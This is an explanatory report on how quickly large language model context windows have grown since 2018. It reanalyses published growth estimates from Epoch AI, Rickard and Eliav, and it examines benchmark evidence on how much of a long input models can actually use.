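# How fast context windows have grown, and whether the growth will continue

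## What a context window is and how its growth is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once, including both the user's input and the model's reply. Developers measure it in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. In June 2023 the standard version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, according to data compiled by the research group Epoch AI. By the autumn of 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a window of about a million tokens.

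The context window is separate from what a model learned in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, which stay fixed in ordinary use. The window holds only the text of the present request. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, compares the window to working memory. Last week's conversation has no effect on today's answer unless the application stores the old text and puts it back into the window.

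### Tokens and their size

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. In an example from Cook's *The difference between tokens and words*, the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "Hello world!" into three tokens: "Hello", "world" with the space in front of it, and the exclamation mark. Longer and rarer words break into several tokens. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per hundred tokens. The ratio differs in other languages.

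The amount of text a token holds also differs between tokenizers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* notes that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, against about 750,000 on the company's earlier models. A window with the same number of tokens therefore holds about a quarter less text on the newer tokenizer. This error is small for windows that have grown more than a hundredfold, but when two makers' figures differ by only 20 or 30 percent, the larger window may not hold more text.

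A context window of a million tokens would hold ten copies of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which is about 75,000 words or 100,000 tokens long, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average-length English novels or 50,000 lines of code. Images fill the window much faster. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens would last about half an hour if a model processes two images of a computer screen each second and each image takes 250 tokens.

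### What has to fit

Few users get the whole window for their own documents. It usually begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer writes and the user seldom sees. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session with the programming assistant Claude Code, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens. Descriptions of the tools that the model may call, such as a web search, take up more. Attached documents and images, all earlier messages and tool results also count toward the window. So do the answer and the reasoning that many models write before it, most of which the user never reads.

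Input and output therefore share the same window. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of an application that reserves 1,500 tokens of an 8,192-token window for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for everything else. The same subtraction applies to the largest windows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

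Conversations fill a window even when each message is short, because the application sends the whole history again at every turn. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task in many steps, also fills its window, because every file it opens and every test it runs adds to the history. When the window is full, the system can refuse the request or drop the oldest text. Raschka warns against dropping text silently, because the oldest text may include an instruction that still applies. Another option is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic recommends it as the main strategy for long-running work. Compaction lets an agent continue a task whose full record would overflow its window several times, but the agent loses whatever the summaries leave out.

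### Why length is costly

Attention is the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier tokens. For every token, the model computes three sets of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into its representation of the current one. This lets the model connect a "she" on page 90 to a name on page 3. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, doubling the length of a text from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The total work rises less steeply, because other parts of the model do about the same amount for each token however long the text is.

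The KV cache stores the keys and values that the model has already computed for earlier tokens. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token must attend to everything before it, so the cache saves the model from recomputing those keys and values at every step. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the size of the cache. Many users can share one copy of a model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so, as Raschka points out, long inputs reduce the number of requests that a chip can serve at the same time. Long inputs also slow down generation, because the model has to read through the cache again for each new token.

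The computing and memory a request needs depend on how much text is actually in the window. A 2,000-token request needs only the computing and memory of a short request, even if the model's window is 128,000 tokens. A maker therefore bears much of the expense of a large window only when customers fill it, and can advertise a length that few of them use.

### Record window, flagship window and usable length

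Claims about the growth of context windows often conflate figures that have grown at different rates. The record window is the longest context window of any model released by a given date. Meta's Llama 4 Scout set the record at ten million tokens in April 2025. This measure excludes an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of the same size, which Google built but, according to Epoch AI, did not release because of its high cost.

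The flagship window is the context window of the leading laboratories' strongest public models at a given date. In the autumn of 2026 it was about a million tokens, a tenth of what Llama 4 Scout accepts. Anthropic gives a million for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has slightly more. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a single window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output together, as 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. This figure is the one that matters to most people who use AI in their work, because a record set by a weaker model does little for a company that needs the strongest one.

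Usable length is the longest input on which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard. It can be much shorter than the context window, because engineers can set a model to accept longer inputs than it has learned to handle. Even at lengths covered in training, accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, an effect that Anthropic's guide calls "context rot".

Epoch AI measures usable length with the "80% length", the input length at which a model's estimated accuracy falls to 80 percent, averaged over two tests. One test asks questions about a long story, and the other asks for a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains a similar one. Llama 4 Scout has a window of ten million tokens, but its 80% length was 464 tokens, about a page of print. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, had a much smaller window of 200,000 tokens but a much longer 80% length of about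 126,000.

A model's usable length depends on the test. The June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest 80% length in Epoch AI's data, at about 877,000 tokens. On a harder form of the conversation test, with seven similar passages instead of one, the same model scored above 80 percent only at the 8,000-token setting. A statement about how fast usable length has grown therefore needs to name the task.

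### The arithmetic of growth

A growth rate needs two lengths and the time between them. Divide the later length by the earlier one, then take the root that spreads this ratio evenly over the years:

yearly factor = (later length ÷ earlier length)^(1 ÷ number of years)

Suppose a company releases a model with a window of 8,000 tokens and, eighteen months later, one with 128,000. The window has grown 16-fold in 1.5 years, which is equivalent to steady growth by a factor of 16^(1/1.5), or about 6.3, per year.

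The doubling time expresses the same rate in another form:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly factor)

A yearly growth factor of 6.3 means a doubling time of 4.5 months. Counting the doublings gives the same result. Growth from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in eighteen months is four doublings (to 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000), or one every 4.5 months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
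|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 30 times | 2.4 months |

The last row of the table is the rate that Epoch AI found for the longest windows between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Large differences in the yearly factor look small when expressed as doubling times. The doubling times for growth of 30 times a year and 10 times a year differ by little more than a month, but after two years the first rate has multiplied windows by 900 and the second by 100.

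Charts of this growth nearly always use a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplication rather than equal numbers of added tokens. The step from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens is therefore as tall as the step from 500,000 to a million. Growth by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate. A line that flattens means that percentage growth is slowing, even if the number of tokens added each year is still rising. For example, a window that grows from one million tokens to two million in one year and to 3.5 million the next gains more tokens in the second year, but its yearly growth factor falls from 2 to 1.75.

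An estimate from two points can change greatly with the period measured. If the invented company releases nothing longer for another eighteen months, the yearly factor over the full three years falls from 6.3 to 2.5, and the doubling time rises from four and a half months to nine, although the two windows are the same as before. With data on many models, analysts can get a better estimate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the lengths against their release dates and calculating the yearly factor from its slope, so that no single release decides the result. The estimate still depends on which models they include and which start and end dates they choose. For example, one unusual model can raise the record window without changing the flagship window.

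### From past growth to future growth

A fitted line describes models that companies have already released. Extending it into the future assumes that companies will keep finding longer windows worth their cost. Part of the argument that they will is about learning, and it depends on two terms.

In-context learning means that a model adapts to what is in its input without any change to its weights. Google reports that a Gemini model learned to translate English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a human who learned from the same materials. The materials were a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and roughly 400 pairs of sentences.

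Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after deployment, by any mechanism. Epoch AI uses this broad definition, under which a model that learned from months of work kept in a very long context window would qualify. Some narrower definitions require the model's weights to change.

If very long context windows turned out to be a practical route to continual learning, companies would have a reason to build them well beyond reading longer documents. That reason would weaken if another method achieved continual learning more cheaply, or if models could not make good use of so much text. The evidence needs to show whether the growth of the past few years is a guide to future growth.

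## Growth rates fitted to released models, and what happened after the fits

Between 2018 and 2026, the largest context window grew about 20,000-fold, from 512 tokens to ten million. The windows of the leading laboratories' strongest models grew about 2,000-fold, to roughly a million tokens. The three published estimates of the yearly growth rate range from less than twofold to thirtyfold. They cover different models and different years, and two of them do not match the data they summarise.

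### The release record

The table shows the context windows of the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with the record window, at eleven dates. The figures before 2023 are for OpenAI's GPT series, as listed in Rickard's 2023 blog post *The Context Length Observation*. Most of the figures from 2023 to April 2025 come from Epoch AI.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Record window |
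|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 512 (GPT-1) | – | – | 512 |
| 2019 | 1,024 (GPT-2) | – | – | 1,024 |
| 2020 | 2,048 (GPT-3) | – | – | 2,048 |
| 2022 | 4,096 (GPT-3.5) | – | – | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | 8,192 (GPT-4) | – | – | 32,768 (GPT-4, long version) |
| July 2023 | 8,192 (GPT-4) | 100,000 (Claude 2) | 8,000 (PaLM 2) | 100,000 (Claude 2) |
| November 2023 | 128,000 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 200,000 (Claude 2.1) | 8,000 (PaLM 2) | 200,000 (Claude 2.1) |
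| May 2024 | 128,000 (GPT-4o) | 200,000 (Claude 3 Opus) | 2 million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 2 million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| April 2025 | 200,000 (o3) | 200,000 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1 million (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 million (Llama 4 Scout) |
| December 2025 | 400,000 (GPT-5.2) | 200,000 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 1 million (Gemini 3 Pro) | 10 million |
| December 2026 | 1,050,000 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1 million (Claude Fable 5.2) | 1,048,576 (Gemini 4) | about 10 million |

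A company's strongest model has sometimes had a shorter context window than a weaker one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with a million tokens and, two days later, the stronger o3 with 200,000. GPT-5.2, its flagship of December 2025, had 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Anthropic's flagship models stayed at 200,000 tokens for more than two years, until the company released Claude Opus 4.6 with a million in early 2026. An Anthropic help page lists Opus 4.6 as one of three models with that length.

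Google's context window shrank instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million tokens from May 2024, and so did an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed seven weeks later with about half as many (1,048,576, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It still handled long documents better, with a far higher 80% length than either predecessor. Google has kept its flagships at about a million tokens since.

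For the newest models, some of the evidence comes from third parties. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the same as OpenAI lists for the preceding GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price but not the window. The reseller NEAR AI Cloud lists the model's window as a million tokens, according to a news item by EconoTimes (2026), and Anthropic gives the same length for Fable 5.1. All four Gemini 4 models have windows of 1,048,576 tokens when developers use them directly, as AI Toolbox (2026) reports, but free users of Google's consumer app get only 32,000.

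The three laboratories' flagship windows are now within five percent of one another. In May 2024 the longest was about sixteen times the shortest.

### Epoch AI's thirtyfold rate

The best-documented estimate, which is also the highest, is Epoch AI's finding that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year. Epoch assembled data on 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025, taking the window lengths from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the release dates from its own database. It kept only the models whose windows were among the ten longest on the day they came out. It estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those window lengths against the models' release dates.

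The line has an R² of 0.76, so the release date accounts for 76 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the window. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI used a bootstrap, refitting the line to each of 1,000 random samples drawn from the data with repeats allowed. It reported a 90 percent interval of 10-fold to 50-fold a year.

The published data are complete enough to check the fit. Epoch AI marks 38 of the 123 models as having had one of the ten longest context windows. A regression on those 38 gives the same R² and a yearly growth factor of about 26, which rounds to 30. Excluding Llama 4 Scout only lowers the factor to about 23.

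The selection rule matters more. The data begin in May 2023, and the first ten models qualified whatever their context length because fewer than ten others came before them. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore counted as frontier models with 4,000 tokens each, although Anthropic had released Claude 2 with 100,000 a week before Meta released Llama 2. Dropping all ten automatic entries from the regression raises the growth rate to about 33-fold a year, so these short early windows don't explain the steep slope, even though they pull down the left end of the line.

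The reason is that the ten longest windows stayed short for many months after the first ten models. In mid-February 2024 the record in the data was 200,000 tokens, but the tenth-longest window was only 16,000. By 5 February 2025 the tenth-longest was a million tokens, more than 60 times as long, while the record had risen tenfold. Much of the thirtyfold rate therefore reflects other models catching up with the longest ones, which can happen very quickly but has to end once they have caught up.

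The recent end of the trend line also depends heavily on one company. Of the ten models with context windows of at least a million tokens in early February 2025, nine were versions of Google's Gemini and one was Alibaba's Qwen Turbo. Several were updates of the same model a few months apart. A bootstrap that resamples individual models treats these releases as independent, although a single decision at Google to offer million-token windows probably explains most of them. The true uncertainty range is therefore probably wider than 10-fold to 50-fold.

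The treatment of ties has an even larger effect. Once ten models had windows of a million tokens or more, another model with a million no longer ranked among the ten longest. Eleven releases between February and June 2025 dropped out for this reason, including GPT-4.1 and every version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout is the only model from those four months that entered the fit. Under this rule, a period in which every company releases a model with the same window adds no points to the regression and so cannot flatten the line. Counting ties with the tenth-longest window throughout the data lowers the growth rate to about 13-fold a year.

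The estimate still holds as a description of the models it covers. Windows grew extremely fast in those two years, and even 13-fold growth a year is a doubling every three and a quarter months. But the figure depends heavily on a choice that few readers of the headline number would know about.

### Two slower estimates

Rickard looked only at OpenAI's models, from GPT-1's 512 tokens in 2018 to GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 in 2023. He wrote that their windows had doubled every year on average, but then proposed a rule that the longest windows would double about every two years. He modelled this rule on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

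The two statements contradict each other, and neither matches his figures. Starting from 512 tokens, doubling every year for five years gives about 16,000 tokens, and doubling every two years gives about 2,900. The actual increase to 128,000 was 250-fold, which is almost exactly eight doublings in five years. That means the length doubled every seven and a half months, or tripled every year.

Yearly doubling fits the earlier part of the list. OpenAI released GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 roughly a year apart, doubling the window each time, and the standard GPT-4 of March 2023 was only slightly behind that pace. OpenAI then raised the window of its flagship model almost sixteenfold in eight months.

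Yearly doubling has worked much better as a forecast than it did as a summary. Three doublings from 128,000 tokens in November 2023 give 1,024,000 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was released that month with a window of 1,050,000. OpenAI's earlier flagships also stayed fairly close to this path, with 200,000 tokens for o1 in December 2024 and 400,000 for GPT-5.2 a year later. Rickard's formal rule of one doubling every two years would have given only about 360,000 by November 2026. But these figures cover only one company over three years, and yearly doubling would have failed badly for Google, whose flagship window halved.

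Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, compared context windows with the amount of text people can concentrate on. For the AI side of the comparison he chose one leading model for each year from 2017 to 2026, beginning with the original transformer at 512 tokens and ending with xAI's Grok 4.20 at two million. The transformer is the design on which nearly all language models now rely. His fitted equation is:

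window after *t* years = 512 × e^(0.59 × *t*)

An exponent of 0.59 means that context windows grow 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. After nine years, the equation gives 512 × e^5.31, or about 104,000 tokens. The two-million-token window at the end of the series is nineteen times that length.

The endpoints imply a much faster rate. Two million divided by 512 is about 3,906, as Eliav states, and spreading that increase evenly over nine years gives an exponent of 0.92, or a doubling time of nine months. An ordinary regression on the ten yearly values in his table, using the midpoint of his 4,096 to 8,192 token range for 2022, gives an exponent of 1.05, a yearly factor of 2.9 and a doubling time of eight months. Forcing the line to start at exactly 512 tokens, as his equation does, still gives an exponent of 0.86. All three exponents lie far outside his 95 percent interval of 0.51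 to 0.67.

The 14-month figure therefore appears to be a calculation error, and eight or nine months fits his data better. Eliav's average increase of 150 million tokens a year also appears wrong, since a rise to two million over nine years is only about 220,000 a year.

His choice of models also lowers the rate somewhat. The text mentions Llama 4 Scout, but the table used for the comparison lists GPT-4.1, with a million tokens, as the leading model of 2025. Replacing the 2025 and 2026 values with Scout's ten million tokens raises the regression's yearly factor to about 3.5.

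### Three phases of growth

With the arithmetic corrected, Rickard's and Eliav's data both show growth of about threefold a year, a tenth of Epoch AI's rate. Most of the remaining gap exists because the estimates cover different years. The record context window grew steadily until early 2023, then extremely fast for a little over a year. Since then, most of its growth has come from one release.

| Period | Record window | Growth per year |
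|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to March 2023 | 512 to 32,768 | 2.4-fold |
| March 2023 to May 2024 | 32,768 to 2 million | 31-fold |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 2 million to 10 million | 6.4-fold |
| April 2025 to December 2026 | about 10 million throughout | about 1-fold (no growth) |

The record context window grew 64-fold in the nearly five years from GPT-1 to the long version of GPT-4, then 61-fold in the fourteen months to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI's data begin near the start of those fourteen months. Eliav's estimate covers nearly all of 2018 to 2026, so it averages this fast growth with the slower growth before and after it.

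Even within the two years that Epoch AI studied, the growth rate of the record context window alone depends on the end date and on whether Llama 4 Scout is counted. The record grew about 14-fold a year from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to Scout's ten million in April 2025. Without Scout, the record in June 2025 was still the two million tokens that Google had reached in May 2024, and growth from July 2023 to June 2025 was a little under fivefold a year. Measured only to May 2024, the same increase was 31-fold a year.

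The choice of release date adds further uncertainty. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, and a day later *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) described its context window as the longest of any large foundation model so far. Epoch AI dates the model to its wider release in May, with two million tokens, while Eliav uses the February date and one million. On Eliav's figures, growth from Claude 2 to Gemini 1.5 was about 46-fold a year, about 50% faster than on Epoch AI's. The three-month difference greatly affects a growth rate measured over about a year, but hardly affects one measured over eight years.

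Several technical changes made the burst possible. One was FlashAttention, a way of computing attention in small blocks that fit in the fastest memory on a chip, so the chip never has to store the whole table of comparisons between tokens. As Eliav notes, this made the memory needed for the comparisons proportional to the length of the text. Rickard wrote that the amount of computation also became proportional to length, but that is incorrect, because the model still compares every token with every earlier one. Another change was rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. According to Rickard, it also helps a model cope with longer texts.

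Developers also found that, instead of training a model on long texts from the start, they could train it on short ones and then extend its window with a further round of training. Rickard calls this the more common method and gives the example of Code Llama, which Meta made by extending Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to 16,000. This helps explain how so many models caught up so quickly. Meta released Llama 3 with 8,000 tokens in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 with 128,000 three months later.

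Gains of this kind are hard to repeat. Google's Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, went from 8,000 tokens in June 2024 to 128,000 in March 2025, a sixteenfold increase in under nine months. The next generation came thirteen months later and only doubled that, to 262,144 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* (2026). Much of the industry settled at 128,000 tokens in the meantime. About 50 of the 123 models in Epoch AI's data have that length, by far the most common.

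The flagship windows of the three leading laboratories have followed a similar course. Their geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, was about 370,000 tokens in May 2024 and is now slightly over a million. It grew about 1.5-fold a year, more slowly than in the years before ChatGPT. All of the growth came from OpenAI and Anthropic catching up with Google.

### The thirtyfold rate against later releases

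In June 2025 the longest window in Epoch AI's data, apart from Llama 4 Scout's, was two million tokens. If growth had continued at 30-fold a year, the longest windows would hold about 330 million tokens in December 2026, eighteen months later, an increase of about 164 times (30^1.5). The figure would be about 63 million at 10-fold, the bottom of the interval, and about 700 million at 50-fold.

These figures start from a fairly low base. The fitted line had reached about six million tokens by June 2025, and extending it to December 2026 gives nearly 800 million. Even tenfold annual growth from Scout's ten million tokens in April 2025 would give more than 450 million by December 2026.

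Flagship models actually have windows of about a million tokens, roughly 1/300 of the thirtyfold projection and 1/60 of the tenfold one. The record, about ten million tokens, is a sixth of the tenfold projection, and Llama 4 Scout set it two months before the projection starts. OpenAI and Anthropic did lengthen their flagship windows after June 2025, each from 200,000 tokens to about a million, or about threefold growth a year.

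The long-run rate in Rickard's and Eliav's data comes much closer. Threefold annual growth from two million tokens gives about ten million in December 2026, which equals the present record. But the record did not climb to that level over those eighteen months. The same rate would also have taken the context windows of Google's flagships from one million tokens to five million, but they did not grow. An eight-year average is a safer guide because a single burst affects it less, but it too can miss a plateau.

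Epoch AI presented its rate as a description of past growth, so the later releases do not refute it. They do show that its interval of 10-fold to 50-fold is not a range of likely growth rates for 2026. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which measures how much the slope would vary with a different sample of models from the same period. This method assumes that one straight line describes the whole period, and it cannot account for a change in trend after the last data point.

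A straight line on a logarithmic scale also fits the early part of many curves that later level off. Two years of data are rarely enough to distinguish continued exponential growth from one of these curves, particularly when the releases scatter this widely. A typical model in the fit lies above or below the line by a factor of nearly three.

Growth already showed signs of slowing when the data ended in June 2025. Apart from Llama 4 Scout, no released model in the data had exceeded two million tokens in more than a year. Google had just halved the window of its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling flagship models with 200,000-token windows, although OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a window of a million. The fit did not reflect these signs because it excluded every release that only matched the longest existing windows.

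A more basic limitation of release data as evidence about the future is that companies choose a context window by weighing what they can build against what customers will pay for. Google, for example, did not release the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. The plateau since 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a technical limit. The rapid growth before it is equally weak evidence that customers wanted ever longer windows, since companies may have been competing to advertise impressive numbers.

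A plateau of twenty months does not rule out another jump either. Anthropic's flagship window did not change between November 2023 and the end of 2025, then grew fivefold in a single release. The record had not changed for ten months before Llama 4 Scout raised it fivefold. One new model with a window of a few hundred million tokens would put the record back near Epoch AI's line, even if nobody could afford to fill the window and the model used the text poorly. Past release dates and window lengths give little indication of how likely such a model is, because they don't show what a longer window costs to run or how much it helps users.

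## Benchmark evidence on how much of the window models can use

Since 2024, the amount of text that models can use well has grown faster than their windows. In June 2025, when asked to pick one passage out of eight similar ones, the best model in Epoch AI's data scored above 80 percent only in conversations of about 8,000 tokens. By September 2026, two models scored above 96 percent on this kind of task at up to a million tokens. The rate of growth is much less certain than its direction, because the main published estimate covers less than a year and the companies that sell the models reported most of the later scores.

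### What the tests ask

The simplest test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. Leading models score nearly perfectly, but Hong, Troynikov and Huber point out in *Context Rot* that the question usually shares words with the needle, so a model can succeed by matching them. A harder test called NoLiMa removes the shared words. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. As the document grows, accuracy falls much faster on NoLiMa than on the simpler test.

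MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes almost the same request several times. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain at eight different points, then ask the model to reproduce the third one. Searching for the word "rain" finds all eight poems, so the model also has to track their order. This example would be the eight-needle version, which has seven distractors, while the two-needle version has one.

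Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model has understood a long story. According to Liu's summary in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), models tested on RULER, an older set of tests, could use far less text than their makers advertised.

### How Epoch AI calculates the 80% length

Epoch AI combines Fiction.liveBench with the two-needle version of MRCR. For each model and each test, it takes the accuracy at several input lengths and fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the length:

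accuracy in percent = a − b × log₁₀(input length)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points lost each time the input grows tenfold. The lines fit fairly well, with an average R² of 0.79. The next step is to find the length at which the line crosses 80 percent:

80% length = 10^((a − 80) ÷ b)

Suppose a model scores 95 percent at 1,000 tokens and 85 percent at 10,000. It loses ten points per tenfold increase in length, so on that trend its score would fall to 80 percent at about 32,000 tokens. If the second score were 87 percent instead, it would fall to 80 percent at about 75,000. A difference of two points, which could easily be chance on a small test, more than doubles the estimated length.

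Epoch AI discards models whose result is below 50 tokens, because they cannot do the task even on short inputs. It then averages each model's results on the two tests. It had Fiction.liveBench scores for 37 models and MRCR scores for 49, but only 30 of the 56 models had both. For the other 26, it estimated the missing 80% length from the other test, using a line fitted to the logarithms of both lengths for the models that had taken both. That line has an R² of only 0.37, so a model's result on one test only roughly predicts its result on the other.

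The average mostly reflects the test on which a model does better. A model that manages 10,000 tokens on one test and a million on the other gets an 80% length of 505,000 tokens, about 50 times what it manages on the first test.

The 80 percent threshold also mixes a model's general ability with its tolerance for long inputs. A model that scored 79 percent at 1,000 tokens and 75 percent at a million would get an 80% length of about 180 tokens, despite losing only four points. Llama 4 Scout's 80% length of 464 tokens therefore means that it does poorly on these tests even when the input is short, not that it can read only a page. Still, users have little reason to fill its ten-million-token window if it misses the standard on a few pages.

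### The estimate of 3,000-fold growth a year

Epoch AI estimated that the 80% length grew 3,000-fold a year, doubling about every month, compared with 30-fold a year for context windows. Both estimates use models that were in the top ten at their release. The 90% interval for the 80% length estimate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year, and the R² is 0.59. The data for this estimate cover only September 2024 to June 2025.

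A regression on the 30 models that Epoch AI marks as frontier models reproduces the result, with a yearly factor of about 2,900. This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out the last model, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, halves the factor to about 1,450. Leaving out the first ten models, which qualified automatically, raises it to about 200,000, ten times the top of the published interval.

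The record 80% lengths grew more slowly than the fitted line. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an 80% length of 6,855 tokens in September 2024, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 876,930. That is a 128-fold rise in a little over eight months, or about 1,100-fold a year. Epoch AI's summary gives a rise of over 250-fold in nine months, which matches the rise of the fitted line over the period. Much of the increase in the records came in the last two weeks, before which the longest 80% length was 141,892 tokens and growth had been about 100-fold a year.

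That final record is partly an extrapolation. Fiction.liveBench only tests up to 192,000 tokens, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates are less reliable for the few models that still scored above 80 percent at that length. If the 876,930 tokens are the average of results from both tests, and the MRCR result was no longer than the model's window of 1,048,576 tokens, then the Fiction.liveBench result was at least 705,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the longest story in the test. If the model had a score on only one test, the other result in the average was estimated from that score.

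Results also vary widely between versions of the same model. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same version date, 25 March 2025, in their names. The experimental release has an 80% length of 122,505 tokens, about nine times the 13,643 of the preview release two weeks later. If the two are the same model, the difference is measurement error, and it equals about three months' growth at the estimated rate. The May version has an 80% length of 25,747 tokens, and the June version's is 34 times as long.

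Some of the growth probably comes from models reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI lists four models twice, once with "8k" added to the name, which appears to mean the model was allowed 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With this allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from 2,341 tokens to 11,250, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18,442 to 141,892. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 improve four- to fivefold. A model that reasons can list the similar passages and count them before choosing one. Users do benefit, but reasoning takes extra tokens and time, and the gain can disappear if a company changes how long the model reasons.

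Usable length can grow faster than the context window only until it catches up, so growth of 3,000-fold a year could not have lasted. Starting from 876,930 tokens, usable length would have reached 2.6 billion by June 2026, far more than any model accepts.

The choice of the two-needle test matters even more than these problems. Epoch AI chose it because it had the most data and separated the models best. On the eight-needle version, the June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of its 80% length.

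### Eight-needle MRCR in 2026

The eight-needle test at around a million tokens is the best way to continue the series, because it is hard enough to show differences between 2026 models and several companies report it. The table lists published scores in rough order of release. Anthropic's figures are for a one-million-token setting, while OpenAI's and Meta's are averages over inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

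| Model | Score near one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 55.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Anthropic made the first large advance. Dubach reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at launch, against 18.5 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. By March 2026 the figure was 78.3 percent, which observers called a new high for long inputs, according to Latent Space's *Context Drought*. Other models with the same window scored far lower. AI Central's *The million token models* gives 26.3 percent for Gemini, and besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* cites 25.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the independent testing site Context Arena.

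The scores for OpenAI's models form the most consistent series, because one company reports the same test over the same range of lengths. CodingFleet gives 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 74.0 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The progress came in two jumps, with no gain between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

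Meta's models improved even more abruptly. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports that the model scores 98.1 percent at the longest setting, up from 55.5 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. Meta does not state the number of needles, but its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol match those OpenAI reports for the eight-needle test. The 43-point gain between consecutive versions may mean that Meta trained the newer model on similar tasks. If so, the gain overstates how much the model has improved at using other kinds of long text.

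The scores are only roughly comparable between companies. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR results from different sources and notes that OpenAI's official figures use a very high reasoning setting. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the highest score from any effort level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have separate versions of the test, and secondhand reports often do not specify which was used. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, but the rise from 36.6 to 96.3 percent within OpenAI's own series is far too large to result from differences in how the test was run.

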